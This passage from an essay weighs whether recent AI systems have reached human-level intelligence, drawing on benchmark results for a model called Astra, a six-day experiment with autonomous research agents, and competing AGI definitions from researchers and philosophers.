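Progress in mathematics was similar. FrontierMath Tier 4 is a set of research-level problems that Epoch AI commissioned from professional mathematicians. The Chinese technology site QbitAI reports that the best model solved about 5% of them when the set came out in July 2025. Epoch later corrected mistakes in the set, and Astra solved 42 of the 43 problems in the new version, which OpenAI rounds up to 98%.

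These results strongly support the argument that machines can reproduce intelligence, particularly because the games were new to the machine. But both tests have definite right answers or winning positions. ARC Prize itself notes that its games have fixed rules and closed-ended goals, unlike most of the world.

### Six days of AI research

In *Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?*, Kirgis, Kapoor and colleagues (2026) tried a task with no right answer to check against. They took the central questions of two papers that researchers had submitted to NeurIPS, a leading AI conference, but not yet made public. One was about how far people can control the "personas" that language models adopt, and the other was about detecting when the data reaching a certain kind of model has changed.

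Each question had its own agent, a language model that can use a computer and work for long periods without supervision. The model was Claude Opus 4.8. Each agent had six days, $3,000 to spend on running the model, and separate funds for experiments. The researchers who wrote the original papers then graded the results as they would a conference submission.

The agents did nearly all the engineering themselves. They reviewed the literature, repaired broken computing environments and ran hundreds of experiments. They did better than most of the researchers' collaborators had predicted. Nine of the eleven who answered had expected the agents to get stuck in errors they couldn't fix.

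The papers were bad, scoring 2 and 1 on a scale from 1 to 6. One reviewer called the experiments "bizarre, and hard to understand". The other complained that the agent had tried a few signals, found that they didn't work, and concluded that no such signal existed.

The agents had plenty of time to do better. One planned to explore the problem for 42 hours but settled on an approach after 5. Neither spent half of its $3,000. Fifteen rounds of automatic self-review produced no recommendation to accept, and the agents mostly responded to the criticism by adding caveats to the same weak findings. With a model running ten times faster, they would presumably have reached the same dead ends sooner.

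The experiment covers only two papers. The graders knew that an AI had written them and had already answered the same questions in their own way. A less invested grader might have been more lenient, though both papers also broke the conference's page limit. When Kirgis and colleagues repeated one of the tasks with GPT-5.6 Sol and different software, the failures were similar. They did not test Astra, so the results may already be out of date.

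### Is this human-level intelligence?

On 6 September 2026, three days after Astra came out, Huang said that AGI had arrived. He did not define AGI, and his company sells AI chips. Axios' *"Welcome to the AGI era," OpenAI says as GPT-6 Astra debuts* (2026) reports that OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, also believes his company has reached AGI, but that he leaves users to decide whether Astra qualifies.

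Others have been more explicit about what they mean. In February, Chen, Belkin and colleagues (2026) answered yes to the question in the title of their Nature comment, *Does AI already have human-level intelligence?* In *Where will AI be at the end of 2027?*, Marcus and Brundage set the terms of a bet using ten tasks based on Marcus's criteria for AGI. Goldfeder, Wyder and colleagues (2026), in *AI Must Embrace Specialization via Superhuman Adaptable Intelligence*, would rather drop the term AGI. Their coauthors include Yann LeCun, a pioneer of image-recognition networks.

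| Who | The standard | The verdict |
|---|---|---|
| Chen and colleagues | Can do almost all the cognitive tasks that a human can | Language models already met it in February 2026 |
| ARC Prize | Can acquire any skill a human can, as efficiently as a human can | Astra is progress, but ARC Prize does not claim that it is AGI |
| Marcus | Ten demanding tasks, of which a machine must do eight to win the bet | Astra may manage one or two |
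| Goldfeder, LeCun and colleagues | Can learn to beat humans at anything important that we do, and can do useful things we can't | A goal for the field to aim at |

Much of the disagreement is about which humans to compare the machines with. Chen and colleagues compare them with individuals. Erika Johnson, writing about their article for the University of California, reports that they sort the evidence into three levels: ordinary conversation, expert work such as winning olympiad medals, and revolutionary science. They think language models have reached the first two, and they don't require the third because hardly any human reaches it. By this standard, the failed research papers matter little, since most people couldn't write a NeurIPS paper either.

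Marcus asks for much more. His ten tasks include writing books that deserve a Pulitzer Prize, writing screenplays that deserve an Oscar, and making Nobel-class discoveries. A machine that does eight of the ten must do at least one of these three. Very few people could pass such a test. Forrester's *AGI Has Arrived, But It’s Just Barely Competent* adds that Marcus had earlier helped to develop a different definition, which requires a machine to match the range and skill of a well-educated adult. That seems a better reading of "human-level". But Marcus is right that Huang's announcement offered no evidence, and that high scores on a few tests don't establish general ability.

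Readers of *Is Artificial General Intelligence Here?*, a post on the philosophy news site Daily Nous, objected to the Nature comment on several grounds. Daniel Story pointed out that the comment's standard covers almost all human cognitive tasks, yet its authors dismiss the demand for a body as a bias in favour of humans. Some cognitive tasks, such as catching a ball, involve controlling a body. The authors reply that Stephen Hawking's paralysis did not make him less intelligent. His case shows that someone can be highly intelligent without moving, but not that such a person can do almost everything other people can.

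The philosopher Tim Maudlin repeated the objection that a lookup table could give the same outputs. He also argued that good exam answers are strong evidence of intelligence in a person, but weaker evidence in a machine that a company built to produce good answers. Similarly, we can tell at a glance that a pear in a grocery store grew on a tree, but a glance would no longer be enough if we learned that many people had spent years making imitation pears. His argument is a sound reason to ask for harder and less familiar tests, but a less convincing reason to ignore the results. The ARC-AGI-3 games are the kind of test that a well-made imitation should fail.

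Goldfeder and colleagues object to the comparison with humans itself. They argue that people are specialists, good at what evolution required of them, and that we overlook our weaknesses because we all share them. Their example is Magnus Carlsen, perhaps the best human chess player ever, who loses to programs that are not difficult to write. Demis Hassabis, the head of Google DeepMind, and Elon Musk had already argued that a brain could in principle learn anything computable, given enough time, memory and data. Goldfeder and colleagues answer that nobody has unlimited time or memory, and that real people can handle only a tiny fraction of all possible problems.

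They are probably right about that fraction, but most possible problems interest no one. The possibility argument requires only a machine that is intelligent across many kinds of task. A machine that could learn everything a person can would meet that requirement, even if neither the machine nor the person counted as "general".
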